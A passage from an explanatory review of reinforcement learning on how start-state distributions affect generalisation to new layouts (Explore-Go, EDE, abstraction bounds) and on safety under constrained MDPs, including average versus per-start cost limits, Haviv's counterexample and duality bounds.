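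Larger changes to the start can lower performance more. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that normally started at the bottom of a grid scored 0.687 with no change and 0.522 when it started on the right-hand side, with the target and obstacles in the same place. Of the five kinds of change compared, only changing what the agent observed lowered the score more.

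However, distance alone is a poor predictor of how much performance drops. Two Humanoid agents can run in the same simulator at similar speeds and still pass through almost entirely different states, because their postures differ. To perform well, an agent has to start close to states from which it has learned to act, and the state representation affects what counts as close. This would explain why Cartpole agents generalised when they observed the state as four numbers but not as images, and why Charniak's agents did much better with a view centred on themselves.

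Randomness during training can reduce the drop in performance by taking the agent into more states, as the random opening moves did in Amidar. During testing, it can also help by freeing the agent from a loop, which is probably one reason REINFORCE beat Q-learning in Charniak's grid. Neither effect is guaranteed, since PPO also chooses its actions at random and still lost 74 percentage points in Four Rooms.

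The measured drop also depends on how performance is scored. Return on Ant fell by about half in Reda and colleagues' widest test, but PPO agents controlling Ant failed in only 3.5% of takeovers in Lan and colleagues' experiments. The first test used arbitrary joint angles and measured return, while the second used poses from successful runs and counted only failures. A four-legged robot that stayed on its feet but barely moved would get a low return in the first test but would not count as a failure in the second.

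## Do varied starts help in layouts the agent never trained on?

The walls, the goal or the background can change between training and use, as well as the agent's position. In several experiments, starting an agent from more places in its training layouts improved its performance in new ones. But the benefit is indirect, and in some cases no choice of training starts is enough.

### A new layout as a new start state

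A contextual MDP describes a family of related environments. Each state consists of a context c and an ordinary state s′. The reset picks the context, which stays fixed for the episode and can determine the walls, the goal, the rewards or the colours on the screen. In the usual test, the agent trains on a limited set of contexts. An evaluator then measures the agent's return in other contexts from the same distribution, without further training.

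Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, show that this is equivalent to a problem about start states, provided the agent observes everything in the context that affects rewards and transitions. Since the context never changes during an episode, the first observation must already contain this information. We can therefore define a new MDP whose states are the agent's observations. It has a single transition function and a single reward function for all layouts, and the context only determines where an episode begins. If the reset picks each training context equally often, the start distribution is

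μ(s) = (1/n) Σ P(first observation is s | c), summed over the n training contexts.

In the 21-cell grid, the three hazards have always been in the same cells. Suppose they could occupy any three of the 24 cells other than the goal, and that the agent sees the whole board. There are then 2,024 possible layouts. A state is a layout plus the agent's position in one of its 21 safe cells, which gives 2,024 × 21 = 42,504 states. The agent cannot get from one layout to another, because none of its moves can shift a hazard. A random start over all the safe cells of one layout therefore covers only 21 of these states, or 0.05%.

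The equivalence fails if the agent observes only its coordinates. Moving up from (3,2) would then be fatal in one layout and safe in another, although the observation is the same in both.

### Reachable and unreachable starts

Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some policy could encounter it during training, given the training starts. They call generalisation reachable if every test start is a reachable state, and unreachable if none is. If an agent trains from the corner of the 21-cell grid, the other 20 safe cells are all reachable, but every cell of a board with a hazard in a new place is unreachable. By this definition, Jiang and colleagues tested reachable generalisation on their 5 × 5 grid.

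An agent can do well from reachable starts without generalising. Every state that follows a reachable start is also reachable, so a policy that is optimal in all reachable states is optimal from any of these starts. A table of the best move in each reachable state would therefore get a perfect score, but it would have no entries for a new layout, and an agent using it could only guess there. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explore-Go*, an earlier version of the work, that an agent can act correctly in every reachable state and still be arbitrarily bad in unreachable ones. A high score from new cells in a familiar layout is therefore weak evidence that the agent will do well in new layouts.

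### A cross with four background colours

It is less obvious why practice in additional reachable states should help in unreachable ones. Weltevrede and colleagues explain this with a small example in which the agent moves on a cross inside a 5 × 5 image, with the goal G in the middle.

```
          N
          .
    W  .  G  .  E
          .
          S
```

The agent can also move directly between neighbouring ends of the cross, for example by moving right from N to E. Without these moves it could never leave the arm it starts on, because reaching the goal ends the episode. Each of the four training contexts has its own background colour (blue, green, red or magenta) and its own fixed start at the end of one arm. On blue, for instance, the agent starts at N, where the best move is down. In the tests, the background is white.

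Once the agent has learned the best routes, it visits only two cells per colour before the goal, or eight states in total. In all eight, either the background colour or the agent's position is enough to determine the correct move, so the data fit both rules equally well. A network that has learned the colour rule has no basis for choosing a move when the background turns white. This is the same kind of shortcut as in policy confounding.

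The agent must choose a move in 32 reachable states, eight for each colour. The colour rule is right in only eight of the 32, or 25%, which is no better than guessing among four moves. The position rule is right in all of them.

Weltevrede and colleagues trained 100 PPO agents in the ordinary way and another 100 from varied starts across the cross. The ordinary agents learned all four training contexts but often failed on white. The agents with varied starts learned more slowly and ended with a similar training return, but did much better on white.

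The researchers compare the extra states to data augmentation, in which a programmer adds altered copies of training examples that keep the same correct answer. A picture of the agent at N on green is in effect a recoloured copy of the picture on blue, and the best move is still down. Nobody has to specify the recolouring, because the agent finds these states itself. The extra states make the network more likely to learn the right rule, but it could still fit all 32 states and choose a wrong move on white.

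Varied starts can break the link between colour and move only because there are several colours. In the 21-cell grid with a single hazard map, the agent's position determines the best move in every cell. A network can therefore choose the best moves without using the hazard markers, whether its starts are fixed or random. Neither prepares it for a grid where the hazards have moved.

### Explore-Go

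If a programmer can reset the agent to any cell, varied starts within each training layout are easy to arrange. Weltevrede and colleagues' method, Explore-Go, produces them without such a reset and without a list of reachable states. Each training episode has four steps:

1. Reset the environment to a training context as usual, and draw a number k uniformly between 0 and a limit K.
2. For k steps, follow a separate exploration policy that ignores the reward and looks for unfamiliar states.
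3. Treat the state the agent has reached as the start of the episode. If the agent has a memory, clear it.
4. Let the agent act normally until the episode ends, and train it only on the experience from this step.

Because the exploration phase varies randomly in length, the starts include both nearby and distant states. In tests, the agent skips this phase and acts normally from the beginning. The name Explore-Go reverses that of Go-Explore, which returns to a known state and then explores from it.

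PPO needs data from its current policy, so it can't learn directly from an explorer's moves. Explore-Go avoids this problem because everything in step 4 comes from the current policy. The only change to PPO's training is the start distribution μ.

Exploring uses up steps that don't train the agent. With K = 50, exploration takes 25 steps on average if nothing ends the episode early. If the agent then needs another 25 steps to reach the goal, half of all steps produce no training data for it.

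### New doorways in Four Rooms

The main test used a version of Four Rooms in which the agent sees the whole map and can turn left, turn right or move forward. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 100 steps. The 200 training contexts differed in the positions of the doorways and goal and in the agent's starting position and direction, which were fixed within each context. The 200 test contexts all had doorway arrangements absent from training, so no training episode could reach them.

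To encourage exploration, the agent received a bonus of 1/√N the first time it tried an action in a given state during an episode, where N is the number of times it had tried that action in that state over all of training. If N was 100, the bonus was 0.1, and repeating the action in that state later in the episode earned no further bonus.

Explore-Go raised the test return of both DQN and PPO, averaged over 20 runs of 8 million steps each. With PPO, it did so even though the training return was lower. Weltevrede and colleagues report the returns only as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

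The comparison was fair to the ordinary agents. The exploration steps counted towards the 8 million, so the Explore-Go agents trained on less data. The researchers also tuned the ordinary agents on a separate set of unreachable layouts. They reused those settings for Explore-Go and tuned only K. K values of 25, 50 and 100 gave similar test results.

However, the experiment did not include agents that started uniformly at random in each training layout, so it doesn't show whether the exploration phase works better or worse than an ordinary random reset, where one is available.

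### More exploration, worse generalisation

If generalisation depended only on coverage, an agent that never stops exploring should generalise best. Weltevrede and colleagues tested this with temporally equalised exploration (TEE), a technique from Jiang and colleagues. Many copies of the agent collect experience in parallel, each with a different weight on the exploration bonus throughout training. In Four Rooms, 50 copies used weights from 0.45 down to about 0.03, while the ordinary DQN agent used 0.01.

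Four Rooms is small enough to list every reachable state and calculate its optimal value V*(s). The experimenters could therefore measure how many state-action pairs each agent had tried, how many states were in its replay buffer, and its value error, the average gap between its own estimate and V*(s) over all reachable states. TEE tried a larger share of the state-action pairs than Explore-Go, but its value error was much higher for most of training and it generalised worse. Raising an ordinary DQN agent's bonus weight to 0.5 made it explore more and gave it a more varied buffer, but its value estimates were no more accurate and it also generalised worse than Explore-Go.

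The researchers' explanation starts with how DQN learns. Like Q-learning with a table, it adjusts each estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state s′. Suppose the best action in s′ is worth 0.8, but the agent has hardly tried it and estimates 0.2. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target is 0.18 instead of 0.72. An exploring agent often passes through s′ without taking that action, so the error remains and spreads to the states before it. Under Explore-Go, the agent arrives in an unfamiliar place and then follows its own policy, trying the actions it believes are best. This corrects the estimates that its targets depend on.

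Wrong targets could harm generalisation because they follow no simple rule. To fit them, a network may have to rely on accidental details, such as a particular combination of colour and position, which replaces the old shortcuts with new ones.

Adding a small share of random moves to an ordinary DQN agent's buffer slightly improved its test return, although its value error rose, so extra coverage can help even when the targets get worse. Adding the exploration phase's experience to Explore-Go's buffer raised the value error and lowered the test return, as the explanation above predicts.

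Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't fully separate the effect of coverage from that of value error, so they don't prove that one trades off against the other. The agents also differed in which states they trained on and how often, and either difference could affect generalisation. Since the optimal values can be calculated in Four Rooms, a cleaner test would train two networks on the same states, one with correct targets and the other with targets that contain typical errors.

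### Exploring where the agent is uncertain

Jiang and colleagues' method for unseen levels, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), combines TEE with a way of choosing what to explore. An agent can be uncertain about an action because it has little experience of it, or because the outcome itself varies. More experience can reduce only the first kind of uncertainty, so EDE seeks out actions with that kind.

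To separate the two, EDE trains a network with M output heads, each of which predicts the whole distribution of returns as N quantiles. The agent's uncertainty about action a in state s is the disagreement between the heads:

σ²(s, a) = 1/(N M) × Σ (θ_ij − θ̄_j)²,

where θ_ij is head i's estimate of quantile j, θ̄_j is the average of that estimate over all heads, and the sum runs over all heads and quantiles. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) plus a weight times σ(s, a). If all heads agree that an action returns 0 half the time and 10 the other half, σ is zero and the agent has no reason to investigate further. This matters with many levels because the same screen can lead to different returns in different levels, and repeated visits will not remove that variation. When Jiang and colleagues used the total uncertainty instead, test scores were much lower.

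Procgen is a set of video games whose levels a program generates. Over five runs per game, EDE's median score on the full range of levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, previously the best method of its type on Procgen. On Crafter, a survival game, EDE scored 11.7%, while the same learner with its usual exploration scored 4.3%. But Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so this result concerns learning across many worlds rather than from a fixed training set.

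Jiang and colleagues also tested the parts of EDE separately on Procgen. TEE alone did worse than the uncertainty bonus alone, and the two together did best. Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go only with TEE, the weaker part. They chose TEE to separate the effect of continuous exploration from that of better exploration, so their comparison does not show whether Explore-Go would beat the full method. EDE also needs extra computation for its ensemble, and Weltevrede and colleagues note that it only works with algorithms that can learn from another policy's data, which rules out PPO.

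### First-person mazes and simulated robots

Weltevrede and colleagues also tried Explore-Go in ViZDoom, where the agent sees a maze in first person and has to find a green vest. The vest could be in one of four places in training and one of 14 others in tests. The agent learned with a version of PPO with memory, and the exploration phase lasted up to 200 of the 525 steps allowed per episode. Over 20 runs, Explore-Go matched the ordinary agent's training return and achieved a clearly higher test return.

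This agent doesn't see the full state, so the argument for treating layouts as start states doesn't strictly apply. The researchers suggest that a similar argument holds for histories of observations, but they don't work it out formally. One plausible reason for the gain is that an agent trained without varied starts learns to check only the four familiar places.

The gains were less consistent on two simulated robot tasks, Finger Turn and Reacher, in which the agent has to move part of a mechanism to a target. The table summarises the results.

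| Agent's input | Training contexts | Runs | Finger Turn | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers describing the robot and target | 5 | 30 | slight gain, of doubtful significance | slight gain, of doubtful significance |
| Images | 30 | 10 | clear gain | no clear gain |

The ordinary agent in the image tests already trained on randomly cropped pictures, a standard form of data augmentation, so the gain from varied starts in Finger Turn came on top of any gain from cropping. In nearly all of these experiments, the agent had to reach a particular place or position. Weltevrede and colleagues expect the method to help with other kinds of task but have not shown this.

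### When no choice of training starts is enough

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study what an agent can carry over when its training and test starts have nothing in common. They assume that the agent doesn't see the full state and groups its histories of observations and actions into a limited number of abstract states. It then learns a policy π that is optimal for the abstract version of the training task. Measured from the test starts, its shortfall is at most

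J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ (E_group + E_shift),

where the sum has one term for the states that the optimal policy π* visits and one for those that π visits. E_group is the error from treating different histories as the same, and E_shift is the difference between the abstract training task and the abstract test task. Each combines an error in predicted rewards with an error in predicted transitions.

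More training on the same starts can't reduce E_shift. Mustakim and Lehnert argue that even with unlimited data and computing power, an agent only learns to solve its training task, and the test task may be too different. The formula is an upper bound, so it can't prove that an agent will fail, but one of their examples shows how an agent can fail.

In that example, the agent stands in a corridor with a goal in the middle. When the episode begins, it sees a sign pointing towards the goal, and it sees nothing useful after that. The sign points right at positions A and C and left at B and D, and C and D are farther from the goal than A and B. An agent that trains from A and B, and remembers only which sign it saw, can also reach the goal from C and D, however far away they are. An agent that trains from A and C fails from B and D because it has never learned what the left sign means.

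Now suppose the training environment contains only positions to the left of the goal. Every sign points right, so the agent can't learn about the left sign from any of these starts. An exploration phase wouldn't help either, since the episode ends at the goal before the agent can cross to the other side. The designer has to add a start that the agent can't reach from the existing ones.

Varied starts are also not enough if the agent treats every history as different. There are infinitely many possible histories, and an agent can experience only finitely many in training, wherever it starts. Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate this on an endless grid where the agent is told only whether its last move took it closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). They calculated a policy using starts within three steps of the goal and tested it from 50 steps away.

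The policy made the fewest mistakes when it used about the last four steps. With one or two steps, it had too little information to tell the direction of the goal. With more than four, it more often met sequences that had never occurred near the goal, and then had to choose at random. The researchers listed every sequence that could arise from the training starts within a fixed number of steps, instead of having an agent learn by trial and error, so insufficient training can't explain these failures.

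In this case, shortening the agent's memory solved a problem that more practice from the same starts would not have. Charniak's agent-centred view helped similarly by making new situations look like familiar ones. But Mustakim and Lehnert chose the grouping by hand, and they leave open how an agent could learn a suitable one.

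## Why do safety constraints make the start distribution matter more?

Without constraints, one policy maximises return from every start state, so the start distribution affects what an agent learns but does not change which policy is best. A limit on average cost removes this guarantee. Higher costs from some starts can be offset by lower costs from others, so the best policy depends on how often each start occurs. It can meet the limit on average and still far exceed it from some starts.

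### One budget for two starts

Suppose every episode lasts one step and begins in state A or state B. In each state the agent can choose a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, or a risky action, with cost 1 and a reward of 4 in A or 10 in B. The average cost must not exceed 0.1.

Suppose also that 90% of episodes start in A and 10% in B. If the agent takes the risk with probability a in A and b in B, it has to maximise

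0.9 × 4a + 0.1 × 10b, subject to 0.9a + 0.1b ≤ 0.1.

Taking the risk earns a reward of 4 per unit of cost in A and 10 in B, so the agent should use its budget in B first. If it always takes the risk in B and never in A, its average cost is 0.1 and its average reward is 1.0, the highest the budget allows. But if this agent starts only in B, its average cost is 1.0, ten times the budget.

Random starts reduce the excess but do not remove it. If half of the episodes start in A and half in B, the best policy never takes the risk in A and takes it in B with probability 0.2. Its average cost is again 0.1, but its cost from B is 0.2, still twice the budget. More data or better exploration would not remove this excess, because the optimal policy itself exceeds the budget from B.

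The wrong training starts can also make an agent too cautious. If the agent trained on the 50/50 mix moves to the 90/10 mix, its average cost is only 0.02, but it earns 0.2 when it could have earned 1.0.

Earlier sections gave reasons to train from starts that differ from the deployment starts. With an average constraint, doing so changes the problem the agent solves unless the programmer corrects for it, for example by multiplying each episode's reward and cost by ρ(s)/μ(s), where s is the episode's start state. The agent can then practise often in B while the cost budget still applies to the average over deployment starts.

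Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example in which safe starts pay for unsafe ones. His post draws partly on Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The agent has a safety score that must average at least zero. In the right-hand state it can only stay, which scores 1. In the left-hand state it can stay, which earns and scores nothing, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but has a safety score of −1. If only the first step counts and a share β of episodes starts on the left, the best probability of staying there is

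p* = (2β − 1)/β

when β is above one half, and zero otherwise. An agent that always starts on the left should never move. If only half of its episodes start there, it should always move, although it then breaks the limit in every one of those episodes. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses the same example and points out that, except at special values of β, the optimal policy is unique and has to choose at random.

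Szepesvári distinguishes between a policy that is optimal from each start state separately and one that is optimal for every mix of start states. In the A/B problem, taking the risk with probability 0.1 in both states meets the first condition, because it is optimal if all episodes start in A and also if they all start in B. But with the 90/10 mix it earns only 0.46 out of a possible 1.0. In some other problems, no policy that depends only on the current state meets even the first condition.

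### Haviv's counterexample

Much of reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it later reaches. Haviv showed that this principle can fail under a constraint in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). Chong, Miller and Adaska work through his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011).

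From state x, the process has an even chance of reaching state y or entering chain 1, a group of states it never leaves. At y, the agent chooses action a, which leads to chain 2, or action b, which leads to chain 3. The agent must keep its expected share of time in bad states at or below 0.125.

| Chain | How the process gets there | Share of time in bad states | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
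| 1 | By chance from x | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | Action a at y | 0.05 | 10 |
| 3 | Action b at y | 0.1 | 20 |

If the agent starts in x, choosing a at y gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, which just meets the limit. Choosing b gives 0.15, so the agent must choose a. If it starts in y, b gives only 0.1, which is within the limit, and earns twice as much as a, so the agent should choose b. The best action at y therefore depends on where the episode began, and an agent that sees only its current state can't be optimal from both starts.

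The same thing happens in the A/B problem if we add the dummy state from the first section, so that every episode starts there and then moves at random to A or B. The agent stays within its budget when we measure from the dummy state, but exceeds it when we measure from B.

Chong and colleagues explain that the change at y occurs because the agent has already used part of its budget. Chain 1 contributes 0.1 to the average, which leaves 0.025 for the episodes that reach y. Half of all episodes do, so the limit at y is 0.05 instead of 0.125, and action a is optimal under that limit.

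The adjusted limit can also become far too loose. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time on average and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the best policy is to squander the winnings, because winning is so rare that what happens afterwards hardly affects the average. The agent takes the risk in B for the same reason when only 10% of its episodes start there.

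Researchers disagree about the remedy. Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, argue that a safety guarantee should not depend on past events. They give each state its own penalty for breaking the limit, and their method chooses b at y from either start, which restores Bellman's principle in this example. But by their figures, b gives 0.15 from x, which breaks the original limit.

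Chong and colleagues also arrive at b, by removing the constraint on chain 1. They argue that constraints should cover only what the agent can control, and no action at y affects whether the process enters chain 1. This is a fair way to judge the decision at y, but it doesn't help someone who has to keep the total harm below 0.125.

Haviv's example depends on groups of states that the process can never leave once it enters them. Misra and colleagues note that research on constrained reinforcement learning commonly avoids this case by assuming that, under any given policy, the process eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts. Long-run averages then don't depend on the start. Under this assumption, the start still matters when episodes are short or costs are discounted.

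### Where the start distribution enters the problem

Constrained MDPs can look hard to solve because each decision affects how much budget remains for the others. But if P, r and c are known, a standard method called linear programming can solve them. It finds the best values for a set of variables when the objective and all the constraints are linear. The variables here are the visitation frequencies λ(s, a), the discounted share of time the agent spends taking action a in state s. The problem is to maximise

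Σ λ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σ λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) λ(s′, a′) for every state s,

Σ λ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) ξ,

with no λ(s, a) below zero. In the condition for state s, the sum on the left runs over actions only. This condition is the balance of flows from the first section, and it is the only place where the start distribution ρ appears. The last condition is the budget. The optimal policy takes action a in state s with probability

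π(a | s) = λ(s, a) / Σ λ(s, a′), summed over the actions a′.

The budget condition adds up costs from all states, so taking a risk in one state leaves less of the budget for the others. Changing ρ changes how much each state contributes to the total, and therefore where the agent should take risks. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a problem with one budget always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state. In the A/B problem with 50/50 starts, that state is B.

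If the agent never visits a state, the formula for π becomes 0/0 there. Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the policy in such a state is arbitrary. Many policies tied in the 21-cell grid for this reason, and a cost budget would not separate them, because hazards off the agent's route add nothing to its cost when it starts in the corner. The risk in B instead arises because the agent visits B so rarely that its average cost can stay within budget even when the cost there is large.

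A safety constraint changes the best policy only if taking risks can increase the return. In the grid, entering a hazard ends the episode without a reward, so the policy that takes a shortest safe route from every cell has the highest return and incurs no safety cost. A cost budget would not change this policy. It would matter if the hazard was a shortcut that the agent could cross without ending the episode.

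### How well does a constrained policy carry over?

Solving the problem again for every possible start distribution can take a long time. Tercan and Ozay show how a single solution can limit how much better the best policy for another start distribution could be. They use the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has. In this case, the dual sets a price η on each unit of cost and a value W(s) on each state. It minimises

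Σ ρ(s) W(s) + η ξ

subject to η ≥ 0 and, for every state and action,

W(s) ≥ r(s, a) − η c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′).

W(s) must therefore be at least as much as the agent could earn from s if it had to pay for its costs at price η. Suppose W₀ and η₀ solve the dual for the original start distribution. For any other distribution ρ₁, the highest reward within the budget, V*(ρ₁), satisfies

V*(ρ₁) ≤ Σ ρ₁(s) W₀(s) + η₀ ξ.

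(Tercan and Ozay write their constraints as minimum utilities. The formulas here restate them as a limit on cost.)

The start distribution appears in the dual's objective but not in its conditions, so W₀ and η₀ still meet those conditions when the starts change. They may no longer give the minimum, but their value can't be below the minimum, so it is still an upper bound on the best achievable reward. Subtracting the policy's own reward under ρ₁ from this bound gives the most the policy could be losing, provided it still meets its budget. The budget is easy to check because the policy's average cost under ρ₁ is a weighted average of its costs from each start.

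For the A/B problem with 50/50 starts, the dual solution has a constraint multiplier of 10 and a value of zero for both states, so the bound is 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 for every mix of starts. The bound is exact when at least 10% of episodes start in B. If all episodes start in A, the bound is 2.5 times the best possible reward, which is 0.4.

The bound was much tighter in Tercan and Ozay's experiments. On 100 randomly generated problems, it exceeded the true value by a median of 0.014% for start distributions fairly close to uniform and 0.297% for those furthest from uniform. Random problems may be unusually favourable, though, because each state can lead to many others, so where the agent starts probably soon stops mattering.

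Tercan and Ozay's other test used a pendulum mounted at the surface of water. The agent applies torque at the pivot to keep the pendulum upright. It has one budget for time under water and another for energy use, which rises with the square of the torque. They divided the pendulum's angles and speeds into 2,500 states and computed three optimal policies, one each for starts near the top, starts near the bottom and uniformly distributed starts.

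They then drew 100 random start distributions. A policy counted as a hit if it met both budgets and came within 0.01 of the best possible reward. The table compares the true hit rates with the rates that the duality bound could confirm.

| Starts used to compute the policy | True hit rate | Hit rate confirmed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Near the bottom | 0.01 | 0.01 |
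| Uniform | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Computing the bound took 0.03 seconds, while finding the true rates took about 16 minutes because the researchers had to solve the problem again for each distribution.

The top-start policy usually failed by exceeding its energy budget. Balancing a pendulum that is already upright takes very little torque, which leaves most of the budget unused. The policy rarely reaches other states from the top, so it can use large torques there without adding much to its average energy use. When episodes begin in those states, the same torques take it over budget. The policy treats these states much as the agent in the A/B problem treats B.

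Tercan and Ozay found that the bottom-start and uniform policies used torque more sparingly, sometimes too sparingly. Both met their budgets across a wider range of start distributions but earned slightly less than they could have. The reward for a single step ranges from 0 to about −16, so even a small loss of reward is enough to miss the threshold of 0.01. The bottom-start policy's hit rate of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that it was unsafe. Tercan and Ozay don't report how often each policy met its budgets, so the hit rates can't be used to rank the three policies by safety.

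Even the uniform policy broke a cost limit on about half of the distributions. This may be because its average cost under uniform starts already equals the limit, so random changes to the start distribution would raise it above the limit about as often as they lower it. The random distributions may also have favoured this policy. Tercan and Ozay drew them from a Dirichlet distribution, and if they used the most common version, each one spread its starts over nearly all 2,500 states. The test would then show little about how the policy performs when every episode starts from a single new state.

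### Average, per-start and almost-sure limits

A designer who cares about safety from each start can use a per-start constraint, which requires V_c(s) ≤ ξ for every possible start s. For the same ξ, this is stricter than the average constraint from the first section, which limits V_c(ρ), and looser than the almost-sure constraint, which limits the total cost of every episode. The table shows the best policy for the A/B problem under each constraint, with ξ = 0.1.

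| Constraint | Chance of risk in A | Chance of risk in B | Expected cost from B | Average reward with 90/10 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 90/10 starts | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average over 50/50 starts | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Per start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Almost sure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a policy meets a per-start or almost-sure constraint depends on which starts are possible, not on how likely each one is. Changing the odds of two starts from 90/10 to 50/50 therefore can't make a permitted policy forbidden, but adding a new start can.

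Some rules that sound stricter than an average constraint have the same weakness. Wachi and colleagues describe a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state during an episode. This probability is also an average over starts. In the A/B problem, if we treat each risk as the probability of entering an unsafe state, a limit of 0.1 permits the same policies as the average constraint.

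*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a policy that meets a per-start constraint also meets the average one, provided some policy can meet the limit from every possible start. This is because an average cannot exceed the limit if none of its values do. The paper's training method uses a second neural network to set a separate penalty weight on cost for each state. The penalty weight rises while the expected cost from that state is over the limit and falls when it is under.

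They tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks, with dangerous actions limited to 10% of the total. In the task where a car drives to goals past obstacles, a version of PPO with an average constraint met the limit on average, at 9.8%, but exceeded it in 47 of 100 test episodes. With per-start constraints, the average was 6.1% and 8 episodes exceeded the limit. In the other task, the per-start method exceeded the limit in 3 episodes, compared with 52 to 73 for three methods with average constraints.

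Part of this improvement may come from greater caution overall, since the per-start method also had the lowest average rate of dangerous actions in both tasks. An episode can also exceed the limit by chance, even from a start with an acceptable expected cost.

The per-start method had the lowest return in both navigation tasks. Ma and colleagues present a theorem that per-start constraints need not reduce the best possible return, but they acknowledge that it relies on strong convexity assumptions. When a policy can meet the limit from every start, the policies that satisfy the per-start constraint are a subset of those that satisfy the average one, so the best of them can at most match the best policy under the average constraint. In the A/B problem with 90/10 starts, the per-start constraint reduces the reward by more than half.

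Per-start constraints can also make an agent do worse from one start because of the constraint on another. If episodes in Haviv's example can begin in x or y, an agent without memory must always choose a at y, because episodes from x require it. An agent that remembers its start can choose b when it began in y. Tercan and Ozay point out that policies that remember the start can cope with any start distribution, but that finding them means solving a separate problem for each start state.

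Some start states lead to a safety violation under every policy. Ma and colleagues give the example of emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, it will crash whatever the agent does. This start is safe at first but unrecoverable. Suppose a safety constraint allows crashes in at most 10% of episodes. If 10% of starts are unrecoverable, those crashes use up the whole allowance, and the agent can take no risks from the other starts. If 11% are unrecoverable, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

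Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that drawing starts uniformly from all safe states inevitably includes some from which the agent cannot avoid a later violation. From recoverable starts, their method maximises reward on the condition that the agent never enters an unsafe state. From the others, it only tries to make the worst violation as small as possible. They prove that if the possible starts include every recoverable state, any policy that meets this condition keeps the agent safe when it starts from any of those states. Wide random starts are therefore useful for safety when the constraint applies to each start separately. However, the proof does not show whether an agent can learn such a policy from limited data.

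Haviv recommended requiring constraints on the long-run average to hold with probability one. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1991) had already shown that if any policy can meet such a constraint, a memoryless policy can get arbitrarily close to the best possible reward.

For a limit on the total cost of an episode, it helps to give the agent a record of how much it has spent. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It begins at ξ, and after each step it becomes

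z′ = (z − c(s, a))/γ.

Later costs count for less, so dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in terms of the next step's costs. If z falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty at every step. The new problem has no separate constraint, and Bellman's equation holds again. One policy is then optimal from every combination of state and remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues also suggest starting training episodes with random budgets, so that a single agent learns to act under many limits.

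With a finite penalty, their method only approximates an almost-sure constraint, and the exact constraint can be impossible to satisfy. In Haviv's example, the process starting from x enters chain 1 with probability 0.5, and there it spends a 0.2 share of its time in bad states. No policy can therefore guarantee from x that this share stays within a limit of 0.125.

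## What does an agent learn about hazards from one corner and from random safe cells?

A cost budget can steer an agent away from a hazard only once the agent has some evidence that the hazard is there. An agent that learns by trial and error usually gets this evidence by entering the hazard, which is what the budget limits. The start distribution affects both how much the agent learns about hazards and how many violations it causes while learning.

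### Eight fatal moves

In the 21-cell grid, the numbers below give how many of the four moves from a cell lead straight into a hazard.

```
row 5    .   1   1   .   G
row 4    1   H   H   1   .
row 3    .   2   H   1   .
row 2    .   .   1   .   .
row 1    S   .   .   .   .
col      1   2   3   4   5
```

Seven of the 21 safe cells touch a hazard, and (2,3) touches two, so 8 of the 84 state-action pairs are fatal. An agent that starts in a random safe cell and moves at random therefore has about a 9.5% chance of entering a hazard on its first move. The nearest hazard is four moves from the corner, so an agent that starts there and moves at random can't enter one before its fourth move, and does so on that move in about 4% of episodes.

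With random starts and random first moves, each fatal move is the first move of an episode once in 84 episodes on average, and it takes about 228 episodes for all eight to occur as first moves. A tabular agent needs to try all eight, because it learns nothing from entering (3,3) from (2,3) about entering the same cell from (4,3).

An agent that always starts in the corner has no such guarantee. Once it settles on the starred route, it learns nothing more about the fatal moves. If its cost estimates began at zero, the estimate for any fatal move it never tried is still zero, so that move looks harmless. The error does no harm unless something pushes the agent off the route.

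### Which starts cause more violations?

A third of the random starts are next to a hazard, but whether random starts cause more violations than corner starts in the grid depends on the stage of training and on what we count. In the table, episodes have no time limit. The trained agent in the last row follows a shortest safe route from every cell but still makes a random move 10% of the time.

| | Corner start | Random start |
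|---|---|---|
| Untrained: first move enters a hazard | 0% | 9.5% |
| Untrained: episode ends in a hazard | 94% | 83% |
| Untrained: hazards entered per 100 moves | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Untrained: hazards entered before first reaching the goal | about 15 | about 5 |
| Trained: episode ends in a hazard | about 0.3% | 2% to 3% |

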